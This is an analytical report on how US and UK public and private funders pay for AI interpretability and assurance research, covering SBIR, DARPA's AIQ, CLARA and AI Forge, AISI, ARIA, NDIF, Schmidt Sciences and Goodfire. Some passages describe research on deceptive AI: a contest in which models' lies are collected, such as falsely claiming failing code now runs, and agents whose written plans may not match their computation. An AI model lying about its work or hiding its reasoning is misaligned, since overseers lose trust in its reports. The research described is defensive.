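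However, the need for a customer can also encourage firms to offer explanations that are plausible but not faithful. If a faithful tool shows that an agent depends on a flaw in its simulator, the office that paid for the agent may cancel it and stop needing the tool, so a reassuring explanation is easier to sell. Unless the buyer tests for faithfulness, a firm that spends money on it gains little over a competitor with a better-looking interface.

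Small contracts limit what firms can attempt. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year including overheads, a $250,000 Phase I pays for two engineers for six months, and a $1.8 million Phase II pays for three or four over two years. A team that size could adapt existing methods to a new agent and run a few user studies. It is unlikely to settle how to recognise a faithful explanation, a question that much larger research groups have not answered.

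The topics also favour applied work. The Air Force wrote in 2021 that it wanted later-stage development "rather than earlier stage basic science and research", and its command-and-control topic specifies work in category 6.2, the Pentagon's code for applied research. There are exceptions, particularly in STTR. In one topic on HigherGov, the Air Force seeks theoretical foundations for neural networks in directed-energy systems because the networks' "black box structure" makes them hard to understand. In another HigherGov topic, it says generative AI lacks credibility for military use partly because it can't give accurate explanations based on its inner workings.

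SBIR is a reasonable way to turn a tested explanation method into something officers can use, but it is poorly suited to finding out whether the method is faithful unless the contract pays someone other than the vendor to test it.

### What award records can show

Public records identify many individual contracts. For example, Federal Compass' *FA864924P0763* shows that the Air Force awarded $75,000 to AI2 Incorporated in May 2024 for a Phase I project on interpretable AI for teams of people and machines. These details don't show whether the project produced a faithful explanation or whether anyone used the result.

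Adding up such records won't give a reliable total for interpretability spending. A search for "explainable" in contract titles would miss projects described in other words and would count the full value of contracts in which explanation was a minor task. The $4.4 billion total for fiscal year 2022 covers every subject and all participating agencies, so it doesn't help narrow the figure.

Topics are no better a basis for an estimate. Their ceilings apply to each award, and the Air Force reserves the right to fund all, some or none of the proposals it receives. At the ceiling of the command-and-control topic, one award would cost $1.8 million and five would cost $9 million. An analyst could make a better estimate by reading the abstracts of winning proposals, which the department publishes, and judging how much of each project concerns interpretability. But firms write those abstracts before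 they begin the work, so the total would only estimate what the department meant to buy.

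## DARPA programmes since 2024: AIQ, CLARA and AI Forge

DARPA has started three research programmes that depend on methods that do not exist yet, whereas SBIR mostly pays firms to adapt existing ones. In AI Quantified (AIQ), researchers look for mathematics that would guarantee what a model can do, whether or not anyone understands its internals. In CLARA, researchers build systems partly from logical rules, so that each conclusion comes with a proof. AI Forge pays universities to study the opaque models that companies already make, with interpretability as one of its main subjects.

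### AIQ: guaranteeing a capability

DARPA's call for AIQ proposals said that methods for guaranteeing what AI systems can do, and when and why they can do it, "do not currently exist". Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers ask industry for ways to guarantee the performance and accuracy* describes current assessment methods as ad hoc and limited to the simplest capabilities. AIQ is based on the hypothesis that mathematics, combined with better measurement and modelling, can provide guarantees.

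DARPA distinguishes between a specific problem, a class of problems and a "natural class". In the alarm example, a specific problem could be the pair of readings 0 and 1, a class could be all four combinations of on and off, and the natural class might be disagreement between sensors, whatever values they report. The counting network solves the class but not the natural class, because it fails when both sensors read 0.5.

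Ordinary testing can already support a limited guarantee. If a model answers a share p̂ of n randomly chosen questions correctly, then with 95% confidence its accuracy p on all questions from the same source satisfies

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln 20 / 2n)

With 600 questions, the square root is 0.05, so a model that scores 93% on them has an accuracy of at least 88%. The formula works for any model, however opaque, but only for questions from the same source. If the 600 questions all asked for plans with 10 steps, the 88% minimum doesn't apply to plans with 20 steps.

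A theory could fill this gap. If mathematicians proved that the accuracy of such a model falls by at most half a percentage point with each extra step, they would know that its accuracy on 20-step plans was at least 83% without testing it on any. But a theorem that allowed a fall of ten points per step would guarantee nothing for plans of 19 steps or more, even if the model was excellent at them. AIQ could therefore produce many correct theorems that are too weak to use.

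According to *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, a notice for researchers at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, DARPA wants mathematicians, statisticians and theoretical computer scientists to lead the teams that develop the theory. Other teams, which include cognitive and behavioural scientists, develop ways to evaluate models and test the theorists' results at scale. The software company Kitware leads one of these teams and is building an evaluation toolkit called MAGNET. Its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* explains that the theorists must predict transformers' outputs with formal guarantees.

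It makes sense to separate the theory from the testing, because a test can show that a model doesn't meet a theorem's assumptions, even though it can't refute a valid theorem. If the theory guarantees 83% and a large test finds 70%, at least one assumption is probably false for that model, and its developers would want to know that before relying on the guarantee.

AIQ's manager, Shafto, reviewed the programme's first year of work in a keynote at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. In the talk's abstract, *Combining theory and benchmarks*, he writes that there is "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". He mentions promising avenues, but no model or capability for which a team has obtained a guarantee.

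Even complete success would leave some questions about individual decisions unanswered. An officer who knows that at least 83% of a model's plans are sound still can't tell whether the plan on the screen is sound, or why the model proposed it.

### CLARA: conclusions that carry proofs

DARPA launched CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering) in February 2026. According to *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* in Military & Aerospace Electronics, it did so because machine learning alone is hard to explain and verify, which slows its adoption in critical military uses.

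Daigle (2026), in *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*, reports that DARPA objects to the way companies usually add logic to AI, which is to attach a reasoning tool to a language model. The language model can translate a question into the wrong formula, and the tool may then return a valid proof that does not answer the question. DARPA wants a much closer combination, in which developers build a system from many small parts such as neural networks, Bayesian models and logic programs.

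A logic program is a set of if-then rules that software applies to a list of facts. For example, a program that plans routes for a convoy might contain two rules:

- A bridge is usable if it is intact and its load limit is above the weight of the heaviest truck.
- A route is open if every bridge on it is usable.

The heaviest truck weighs 32 tonnes, and a database lists bridge A's load limit as 40 tonnes. A neural network classifies the bridge as intact from an aerial photograph. The software infers that the bridge is usable and, if the route has no other bridges, that the route is open.

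The proof lists these facts and rules in order, so an officer can see where each fact came from. If the photograph is two weeks old, the officer knows which fact to doubt and can send a drone to check the bridge. A single network that turned maps and photographs directly into a route would not produce such a list. The proof is also a faithful explanation of how the rules were applied, because the software reached its conclusion by exactly those steps.

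Software can apply simple rules like these quickly, repeating them until nothing new follows. More expressive rules can require searches as hard as the 3-SAT puzzle that makes networks difficult to verify. DARPA therefore also wants the reasoning to be computationally tractable, according to Daigle.

Some of the rules may come from data. A program could learn from transport records that a bridge is usable if trucks crossed it the day before. The rule might be dangerous in a war, but a person can read it and object, which is much harder with a list of weights. The boundary between learning and reasoning is not always obvious. In an amendment to the call, DARPA (2026) had to distinguish Bayesian logic programs used for reasoning from those used for machine learning.

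### What a proof is worth when a premise is learned

One premise in the example, that bridge A is intact, is the output of a neural network. If the network were wrong and the bridge had collapsed, the proof would look the same.

The risk grows with the number of learned premises. Suppose a share e of the network's "intact" reports are false, and a route has k bridges. The chance that at least one of the reports about the route is false then lies within these limits:

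e ≤ P(at least one false report) ≤ ke

If e is 1% and the route has 20 bridges, the chance of at least one error is between 1% and 20%. It is close to 1% if errors nearly always occur together, for instance because all the bridges appear in one misleading photograph, about 18% if they are independent, and 20% if no route ever has more than one. A system could therefore give valid proofs that routes are open and still be wrong about almost one route in five.

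The software could attach this probability to its conclusion, but it would need a reliable value for e. The value engineers measured in peacetime may be far too low for bridges under smoke or camouflage nets. AIQ's theorists are looking for guarantees that hold under such conditions, so progress in AIQ would make CLARA's proofs more useful.

The proof also depends on what the network is detecting when it assigns a label. If most of the intact bridges in the training photographs had traffic on them, the network may have learned to treat vehicles as a sign that a bridge is intact. It might then label a broken bridge as intact because trucks are queuing in front of the gap. The rules would be applied to that label as usual, and nothing in the proof would alert the officer to the error.

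CLARA's approach therefore reduces the interpretability problem but does not remove it. Investigators would still have to understand a classifier, but it would have one defined job, and they could check its answers by visiting bridges. If the whole planner were opaque, they would have to judge entire routes, where the right answer is much harder to establish. The benefit depends on how much of the decision people can express in rules. If a system's only rule is "attack if the network recommends it", a proof that the decision follows from the rules gives no more assurance than the network's recommendation.

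### CLARA's terms

DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) defines assurance as "verifiability with strong explainability to humans", based on automated proofs and vetted building blocks of logic. Someone asked whether the proofs would be enough to demonstrate this explainability, or whether teams should plan to seek ethical approval for studies with people. DARPA replied that it didn't expect teams to plan for such approval, except those responsible for independent verification.

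This is a big change from XAI, which relied heavily on user studies. A 400-step proof may be faithful and still be useless to an officer with a minute to decide. DARPA's emphasis on hierarchy may help, because software could first show that all 20 bridges are usable, then display the evidence for any one of them on request. But the developers may not find out whether people can follow their proofs unless the independent evaluators run user studies.

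A CLARA team can receive at most $2 million for a feasibility study and an optional proof of concept combined, according to SamSearch's copy of the official notice, *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (2026). Any money the team contributes counts towards that limit. The limit is close to the ceiling for an SBIR prototype, but the work is less applied. Slides of the same title by the programme's manager (Grosof, 2026) place CLARA in category 6.1, the Pentagon's code for basic research.

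Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* describes two technical areas, one for developing the high-assurance methods and one for building software libraries that let the different parts work together. DARPA accepted proposals until 17 April 2026 and planned to start the programme on 22 June, so it is too early to expect results.

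### AI Forge and a renamed partner

AI Forge goes back to one line in *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025. The plan called for DARPA to lead a programme to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems and adversarial robustness. DARPA was to work with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, and with a centre at NIST.

DARPA's launch announcement, *AI Forge* (1 June 2026), sets out 15 research challenges, five for each subject. Control means getting AI systems to carry out their operators' intentions reliably, and adversarial robustness means withstanding deliberate attacks, including backdoors. The challenges came out of a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA planned to revise them every six months.

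The NIST centre was originally the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, NIST (2025) announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its current name. The latest change probably follows from a September 2026 presidential order for federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

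The centre's work overlaps only partly with AI Forge. It mainly evaluates commercial and foreign systems for dangerous capabilities and security flaws, including backdoors, and helps develop voluntary standards. NIST doesn't list interpretability among the centre's main tasks.

### Five interpretability challenges

*AI Forge*, DARPA's guide for university applicants, sets the goal of "operational interpretability". Researchers should give particular users methods to anticipate failures and oversee a system, and should measure those methods on benchmarks relevant to military missions. In describing the five challenges, DARPA concedes that the field is far from this goal.

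DARPA writes that many current methods show only that a feature mattered. It wants to know which internal mechanisms cause a decision, how they will behave under stress, and how they change during operation. Researchers can already do a little of this for single prompts, as when they replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal features for Texas with those for California. DARPA wants operators to be able to predict and audit a model's behaviour this way during missions, when nobody can pick the prompts that are easiest to trace.

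DARPA also suggests that if a model trained on scientific data has found a pattern people don't know about, researchers might be able to use these tools to extract it.

An operator without access to a model's internals may need to find out why the system failed after a long series of interactions. DARPA says that today's black-box tests cover only short periods. For example, a software agent that orders spare parts for a fleet might misread a part number at step 212, save it in its memory, and by step 1,000 have filled a warehouse with the wrong filter.

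If investigators have a saved copy of the agent and its surroundings at every step, they can restart it from any point. The agent goes wrong in 16 of 20 runs when restarted from step 500, but in only one of 20 when restarted from step 125, so the decisive step is probably between the two. Investigators can locate that step in about ten rounds, or 200 runs, by repeatedly halving the range.

Nobody can rewind a real supply chain, so the investigators need a faithful simulator. The method also assumes one decisive step. DARPA names gradual drift as another possible cause, which would make the failure rate rise slowly across restart points rather than jump at one of them. DARPA therefore asks for tools that monitor a system continuously and keep records that others can verify.

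DARPA says that "interpretability methods do not currently scale" because they depend on experts who analyse each case individually. At three hours per attribution graph, one analyst would need well over a year to trace one decision at each of the agent's 1,000 steps.

DARPA recognises that automating the explanations, the obvious remedy, may produce fluent but unfaithful accounts, and that users may trust them too much. It now names this as a research problem, which is an advance because XAI and the SBIR topics did little about it. The agency wants continuous verification alongside the explanations.

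If a tool writes 10,000 explanations a day and 2% are false, users get 200 false explanations daily. A checker that catches 90% of them leaves 20. But if the tool and the checker are both language models with similar training, the checker may accept the plausible mistakes the tool tends to make, and far more than 20 could get through.

DARPA wants to know why an agent that sets goals, makes plans, uses tools and updates its memory took a whole series of actions. If an agent ordered 4,000 filters, the reason might be spread over the model's weights, a note in its memory and a result from a search tool. An attribution graph for one token would cover only what happened inside the model as it produced that token.

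DARPA suggests building behavioural "fingerprints" that link a pattern of actions to a known type of failure or a particular training process. It also hopes to reconstruct an agent's internal state and show how far ahead it plans. The agent's own written plan may not match its computation, so reading the plan may not be enough.

**Scientific discovery.** The last challenge is to evaluate AI systems whose scientific work is beyond human experts' ability to judge. DARPA acknowledges that standard benchmarks are often too narrow and that many tasks have no immediate ground truth. It wants methods that combine uncertain judgements from people and AI systems, and tests of whether those judges are reliable.

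This is an important problem, but much of it isn't about interpretability. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing how a model found it, and a chemist can repeat an experiment. Interpretability might help where neither check is possible, for example if it could show whether a model's prediction relied on a chemical mechanism or on a quirk in the data.

### How a project gets funded

DARPA set up a forum of universities, companies and government agencies to choose and supervise the research. In June 2026 it asked universities to describe their abilities and interests, and says it received nearly 130 responses. The *About AI Forge* page by GovSignals, the company that runs the forum's website, lists 129 participating institutions.

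In each cycle, a university can submit one abstract of up to five pages, on one challenge. Riverside Research collects the abstracts, and a governing council invites some of the teams to present their proposals at a Pitch Day. The council then selects the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates the contracts. The projects, called Project Ventures, last 12 months and end with a demonstration to the council. National laboratories can't take part, and project leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents.

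DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), the June request to universities, describes projects of between $750,000 and $3 million "or higher", with several awards a year, but GovSignals reports a cap of $1.5 million for the first cycle, including labour and overheads. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year, like the engineers in the SBIR example, the cap pays for six researchers for a year. Computing time comes on top of the cap, with applicants estimating how much they need, which considerably helps any team that has to train its own transcoder.

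The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, a reprint of a Pentagon press release, puts AI Forge at $40 million. The release doesn't include the number of years this covers or the share that comes from NSF. The money would pay for 26 projects at $1.5 million each across all of AI Forge's subjects, if none of it went on administration or computing. XAI, which covered only explanation, cost more than $40 million.

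A one-year term suits some of the challenges better than others. In that time, a team could probably build and test a tool that locates decisive steps in an agent's records. The team is unlikely to establish the "broadly applicable causal science of model behavior" that DARPA hopes for, particularly if it has to recruit staff first. It could continue the work in a later project, but it would have to compete again, and the challenges may have changed by then.

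AI Forge's ownership rules are better for outside checks than SBIR's. Teams should release their results under a permissive open-source licence. Anyone could then test a published tool's explanations by running it on a randomised network or on a model with a planted behaviour.

DARPA's hypothesis for the programme is that research in these areas, shared before companies compete over products, will help industry and federal agencies adopt AI innovations faster. But a good interpretability tool may sometimes slow adoption by showing that a system isn't ready. Such a tool could look like a failure if DARPA judged the projects mainly by how many agencies adopted AI afterwards.

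### The first awards and the second cycle

The first cycle had closed by late August 2026, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. At that time, the forum's website showed no active projects or published outcomes, and DARPA doesn't appear to have announced any winners since. Projects last 12 months, so even those that started in the autumn would not finish until late 2027.

DARPA has published its challenges for the second cycle. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges, and assurance is now a separate subject.

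| Subject | Challenges in first cycle | Challenges in second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 5 | 2: predict emerging failure; establish causal accountability |
| Control | 5 | 3 |
| Adversarial robustness | 5 | 2 |
| Assurance | – | 2: verify scientific outputs of systems that exceed human expertise; maintain defensible mission assurance over time |

The challenge on scientific discovery has moved from interpretability to assurance, where it fits better. The other assurance challenge resembles a former control challenge on tests that predict how an agent will perform in a mission. DARPA seems to have recognised that people can sometimes justify trust in a result or system without understanding its internals.

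The two remaining interpretability challenges concern predicting failures, finding their causes and correcting them. This is narrower than the original aim of making AI systems understandable. It is also easier to test, because a team can plant a fault in a system and measure how early its tool warns of the failure and whether it identifies the right cause.

Automated explanation and the interpretability of agents no longer have their own headings. Researchers may still be able to work on both under the new ones, since predicting an agent's failures requires following what it does over many steps. But DARPA identified scale as a basic weakness of the field in June, and nothing suggests that anyone has solved it since.

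GovSignals announced that the next schedule would appear on 23 October. The page still had the same notice in late November, so the schedule may be late. Universities that lost in the first cycle can submit revised ideas that match the new challenges.

### Does industry neglect these problems?

DARPA justifies AI Forge by arguing that its challenges have no immediate commercial payoff, so private industry leaves them "underfunded and under-explored". DARPA gives no figures to support this, and the claim is hard to defend for interpretability in general. Attribution graphs and the Jacobian lens both came from Anthropic, and Google DeepMind has its own interpretability team. DARPA credits "promising academic research" with the foundations of causal interpretability, which leaves out much of the best-known work.

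Companies also have commercial reasons to do this research. A customer whose agent orders the wrong parts will want an explanation from the company that sold it. Tom's Hardware reports numerous security incidents with AI systems, and says that Anthropic listed existential risk to humanity among the risk factors in its investor prospectus. Such risks give a company good reason to find out what its models are doing.

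The workshop doesn't show that AI companies neglect these problems either. Eight companies helped draw up the challenges, which suggests that they consider the problems important. The companies also benefit if the government pays universities for research they can use for free, so they had little reason to object when DARPA described the field as underfunded.

The argument is much more convincing for particular parts of the problem. A company can look inside its own model, so it has less need for methods that work without that access. An army that buys the model may depend on them. The company also may not want customers to be able to prove that its model caused a failure. Few commercial customers need explanations of radar signals or targeting decisions. Outsiders usually can't repeat a company's experiments on its closed models, so independent teams that publish open-source tools would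 add something even to subjects that companies already study intensively.

Whether AI Forge can supply this independence depends partly on what access the teams get. GovSignals tells applicants to estimate the computing time or "model credits" they need, and says the first cycle uses cloud services. It doesn't say whether the credits include access to a model's activations. If the credits only let teams send prompts, they can investigate long-term failures of the most advanced models but will have to study causal mechanisms on open models.

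## Who else pays, and how much

Outside DARPA and SBIR, the largest sums come from philanthropists and venture capitalists. In 2026, Coefficient Giving, a US grantmaker, approved a $160 million grant for AI safety research, four times the Pentagon's figure for AI Forge. But few funders pay for interpretability alone, and the AI companies behind the best-known work apparently don't publish what they spend on it.

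### Two British programmes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. Interpretability is one of its subjects, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, and AISI had picked 60 projects from more than 800 applications, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

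AISI describes three of the 60 projects, and none involves reverse engineering an existing model. LawZero, a non-profit, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, but LawZero would still have to show that the components rely on what they write. Researchers at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. This could make training more predictable without making the finished network easier to understand. The third project applies the economics of incentives to AI.

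The UK government promised a second round for summer 2026 in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another British public funder, has backed a programme with £59 million, which it describes in *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA originally wanted to show that powerful AI could work behind a "gatekeeper", which would let it act only with mathematical guarantees of safety. It planned to give a non-profit £18 million to develop the machine learning for this. It paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals, then cancelled the award.

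Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, says ARIA changed course because AI had improved faster than it expected and an international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved the £18 million to open-source tools that AI agents can use to write and check proofs, and chose cybersecurity as the first application. In 2026 it offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each "blue team" that builds secure software, and £2 million to £3 million to a "red team" that attacks it, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

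Most of this work avoids the need for interpretability. Suppose a network controls a power grid that should run at 50 hertz. If someone proves that the squared distance from 50 shrinks at every step, from any frequency in a stated range around 50, then a frequency that starts in that range can never drift further from 50 than it started. Nobody has to know how the network achieves this. Ammann wants AI systems to search for such certificates, which are hard to find but much easier to check. She expects trust to depend increasingly on the specification and its assumptions, which people still have to audit.

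### US grants to universities

NSF pays for equipment that outside researchers lack. It announced $9 million for a shared service at Northeastern University that lets scientists study the inside of large models, according to the university's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*. The service, NDIF, says its computing capacity comes from Delta, a separate NSF project at the University of Illinois. A small university group can use it to experiment on a model too large for its own computers, if the developer has released the weights.

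The Department of Defense also funds basic research through its Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative. One award provides $7.5 million over five years for a project called SOLIR (Ventsias, 2026). Researchers at Rutgers and four other universities will develop mathematics for combining machine learning with logical rules, much as CLARA's teams do. The SOLIR researchers want to find out which concepts and rules a system needs for a task, and how far they can compress this knowledge without harming the reasoning. They plan to test open-source software on autonomous systems and emergency response. An even split would give each university $300,000 a year, enough for a few researchers.

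### Schmidt Sciences and the hidden lies

Schmidt Sciences, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's foundation, has a programme devoted entirely to interpretability. In its 2026 call, it asked for tools that detect when a language model deceives its users and steer it away from doing so. The tools must outperform methods that have no access to the model's weights. Several tools in *AuditBench* that use a model's internals would have failed this requirement, because tools that only varied the prompts did better. The foundation also rules out work on better sparse autoencoders unless the researchers measure whether the autoencoders help detect or prevent deception.

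Schmidt Sciences is also running a contest with NDIF and the research group Cadenza Labs. Under the rules in *Red Team*, red teams collect lies told by language models, and blue teams build general detectors without seeing those lies beforehand. A model counts as lying if it states something it believes to be false. The organisers infer its beliefs from the answers it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. For example, a model that has just seen its code fail the tests would be lying if it said the code now runs.

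A red team gets $10,000 and up to $2,000 of computing to build its dataset, and another $15,000 if the dataset meets an agreed specification. Blue teams practise on 72,863 labelled examples from four open models. The organisers scheduled the blue teams' stage for late summer 2026.

Hiding the lies from the blue team is sensible, because a team that knew them could train a detector for those cases alone. The labels are harder to defend, because consistent answers may reflect a habit rather than a belief. A detector could therefore score well by flagging answers that are unusual for the model, whether or not they are lies.

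### Coefficient Giving and smaller donors

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that the organization gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and will give $1 billion in 2026. These figures include policy work. Its technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*.

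Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, previously AISI's chief scientist. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes it as the foundation's largest AI safety grant ever. According to NeuronFeed's *Resolution secures $160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research*, $52 million of the grant depends on hiring targets and computing needs. Resolution works on alignment in general, including its theory.

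Useful interpretability tools have cost far less. In July 2023, donors on the funding platform Manifund gave Neuronpedia, the website that now hosts attribution graphs, its first funding, a grant of $2,500. They also gave $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, who released a widely used software library for sparse autoencoders. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* presents both grants as successes in an appeal for donations, so they don't show how a typical small grant turns out.

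### Companies and their investors

Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, has announced three rounds of investment. The first raised $7 million (01net, *Goodfire Raises $7M to Break Open the Black Box*). The second raised $50 million (Goodfire, *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*), and Anthropic was among the investors. The third, in February 2026, raised $150 million and valued the company at $1.25 billion (Goodfire, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*).

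Goodfire's platform is meant to help customers find out what a model has learned, change its behaviour and monitor it in use. The company says it has halved a language model's hallucinations by using interpretability in training. It also says it found a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease by reverse engineering another firm's model. Scientists can check such a marker against patient data, so they don't have to trust the account of the model's internals.

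Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own interpretability teams, but neither team's cost seems to be public. Salaries would be only part of that cost, because the teams also use the companies' chips and models.

### Why the sums don't add up

| Funder | Sum and period | Who can get it | What it pays for | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Alignment Project | £27m; £50,000 to £1m per project in the first round | Researchers in any discipline, worldwide | Alignment research | Each project has its own plan |
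| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59m, mid-2024 to end of 2027 | Universities, companies and non-profits | Formal verification, now mainly for cybersecurity | Proofs that a computer can check, and software that withstands attack |
| Schmidt Sciences, interpretability call | $300,000 to $1m per project, one to three years | Universities, laboratories and non-profits, worldwide | Detecting and preventing deception | Beating methods that can't see the weights |
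| Coefficient Giving | About $400m in 2025 and $1bn expected in 2026 | Mostly organisations it finds itself | AI safety of all kinds | Its grantmakers' judgement |
| NSF, for NDIF | $9m, in instalments | Northeastern University | Access to the inside of large models | Experiments by scientists elsewhere |
| Department of Defense, SOLIR | $7.5m over five years | Five universities | Combining learning with logical rules | Working software in test scenarios |
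| Investors in Goodfire | $207m in three rounds | One company | Interpretability products and research | Customers and a higher share price |

Some of these sums are upper limits. A record on HigherGov shows that NSF had committed $6.2 million of NDIF's $9 million, and committed money may be unspent. The sums also cover different periods, since Coefficient Giving's estimates are for single years and SOLIR's award covers five.

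The bigger difficulty is that most of the money isn't for interpretability. If interpretability's share of Coefficient Giving's estimated total for 2025 was between 5% and 20%, it would be between $20 million and $80 million. The difference between these guesses is more than six times NDIF's entire award.

Adding the rows would also count some money twice. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, so that money would appear again in any total that included OpenAI's own spending. ARIA and Schmidt Sciences also support the project. Computing complicates the total too. According to DIGIT, the project's initial support included up to £5 million in cloud credits, which may cost the provider less than their face value. NDIF gets its computing from Delta, so the $9 million doesn't include that cost.

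Goodfire's $207 million has to cover sales and customer support as well as research, and its $1.25 billion valuation is investors' estimate of what the company is worth, not money it can spend. A total that left out the AI companies' own teams could easily miss some of the largest budgets in the field.

### What each kind of money is good for

An AI company can give its researchers the weights of its newest model and the chips to study it. Few outside funders can match this, although computing is less of an obstacle for small models. A transcoder on a 9-billion-parameter model takes an estimated 3,800 chip-hours, which would cost about $11,000 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour, far less than the smallest Schmidt grant. The company's advantage is much greater with its largest models, because outsiders couldn't access the weights even if they had the chips.

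Companies favour research that improves their own models, and a firm like Goodfire also needs customers. These incentives can produce useful tools quickly but, like SBIR funding, they can also reward explanations that merely reassure the buyer.

Government grants can support work with no obvious buyer. SOLIR's researchers have five years, while AI Forge projects last 12 months and most SBIR prototypes two years. Public funders aren't always patient, though. ARIA had defensible reasons for dropping a central part of its plan less than two years after publishing it, but teams that had spent months on proposals lost the chance to compete for the £18 million.

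Foundations can move faster and take larger risks. Coefficient Giving says it has shortened its investigations and made most of its largest grants on global catastrophic risks in the current year. But very few people decide which grants to make. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal, a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. If a few grantmakers lose interest in a method, its supporters may have trouble finding money elsewhere.

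### Should public money pay for checking?

One argument is that governments should spend less on inventing interpretability methods and more on testing them. Companies already have reasons to invent methods, but they choose which results to publish and which rival methods to compare their own with. Anthropic's researchers, for example, judged for themselves how often their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight, and an outside team might have judged differently. A company that uses its own method to argue that its model is safe to release also has money at stake in the result.

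Some developers accept part of this argument. Mia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said when the company joined the Alignment Project that the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". OpenAI now provides about a fifth of the project's fund, which pays for some of those teams, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contribute. This is better than a company evaluating its own work, because AISI organised the selection and used expert reviewers. But researchers who hope for another grant may still hesitate to embarrass a donor.

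The field is also small. Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, is on the Alignment Project's advisory board, and Bloom now leads AISI's work on model transparency. Excluding everyone with a connection would remove many of the people best able to judge the work. Blind tests are a more practical safeguard because they limit how much reviewers and competitors can favor their friends.

The main objection to relying on outsiders is that they can't access the models that matter. NDIF can offer only models whose weights are available to it, and a tool that works on those may fail on a newer closed model. AISI says its staff have priority access to top models, but this doesn't necessarily give its grantees access to the activations. On this view, public money would fund careful tests of the wrong models, while company staff could test the models that matter, but less independently.

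The lie-detection contest could show how serious this objection is, because the organisers want to measure how much access to weights and activations adds to tools that use only text. If it adds very little, outsiders could check closed models for lies by sending them prompts. If it adds a lot, governments would have good reason to demand that access. Schmidt Sciences considers probes trained on a model's activations the best current way to detect deception, which suggests that access will matter.

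Outsiders can find out that a method is bad without access to closed models. A tool fails if it can't find a behaviour planted in an open model, or if it does equally well on a randomised network. If a tool passes, someone independent still has to run it on a closed model to learn whether it works there. A government could make such testing a condition of buying the model. Foundations and universities can't do this on the same scale.
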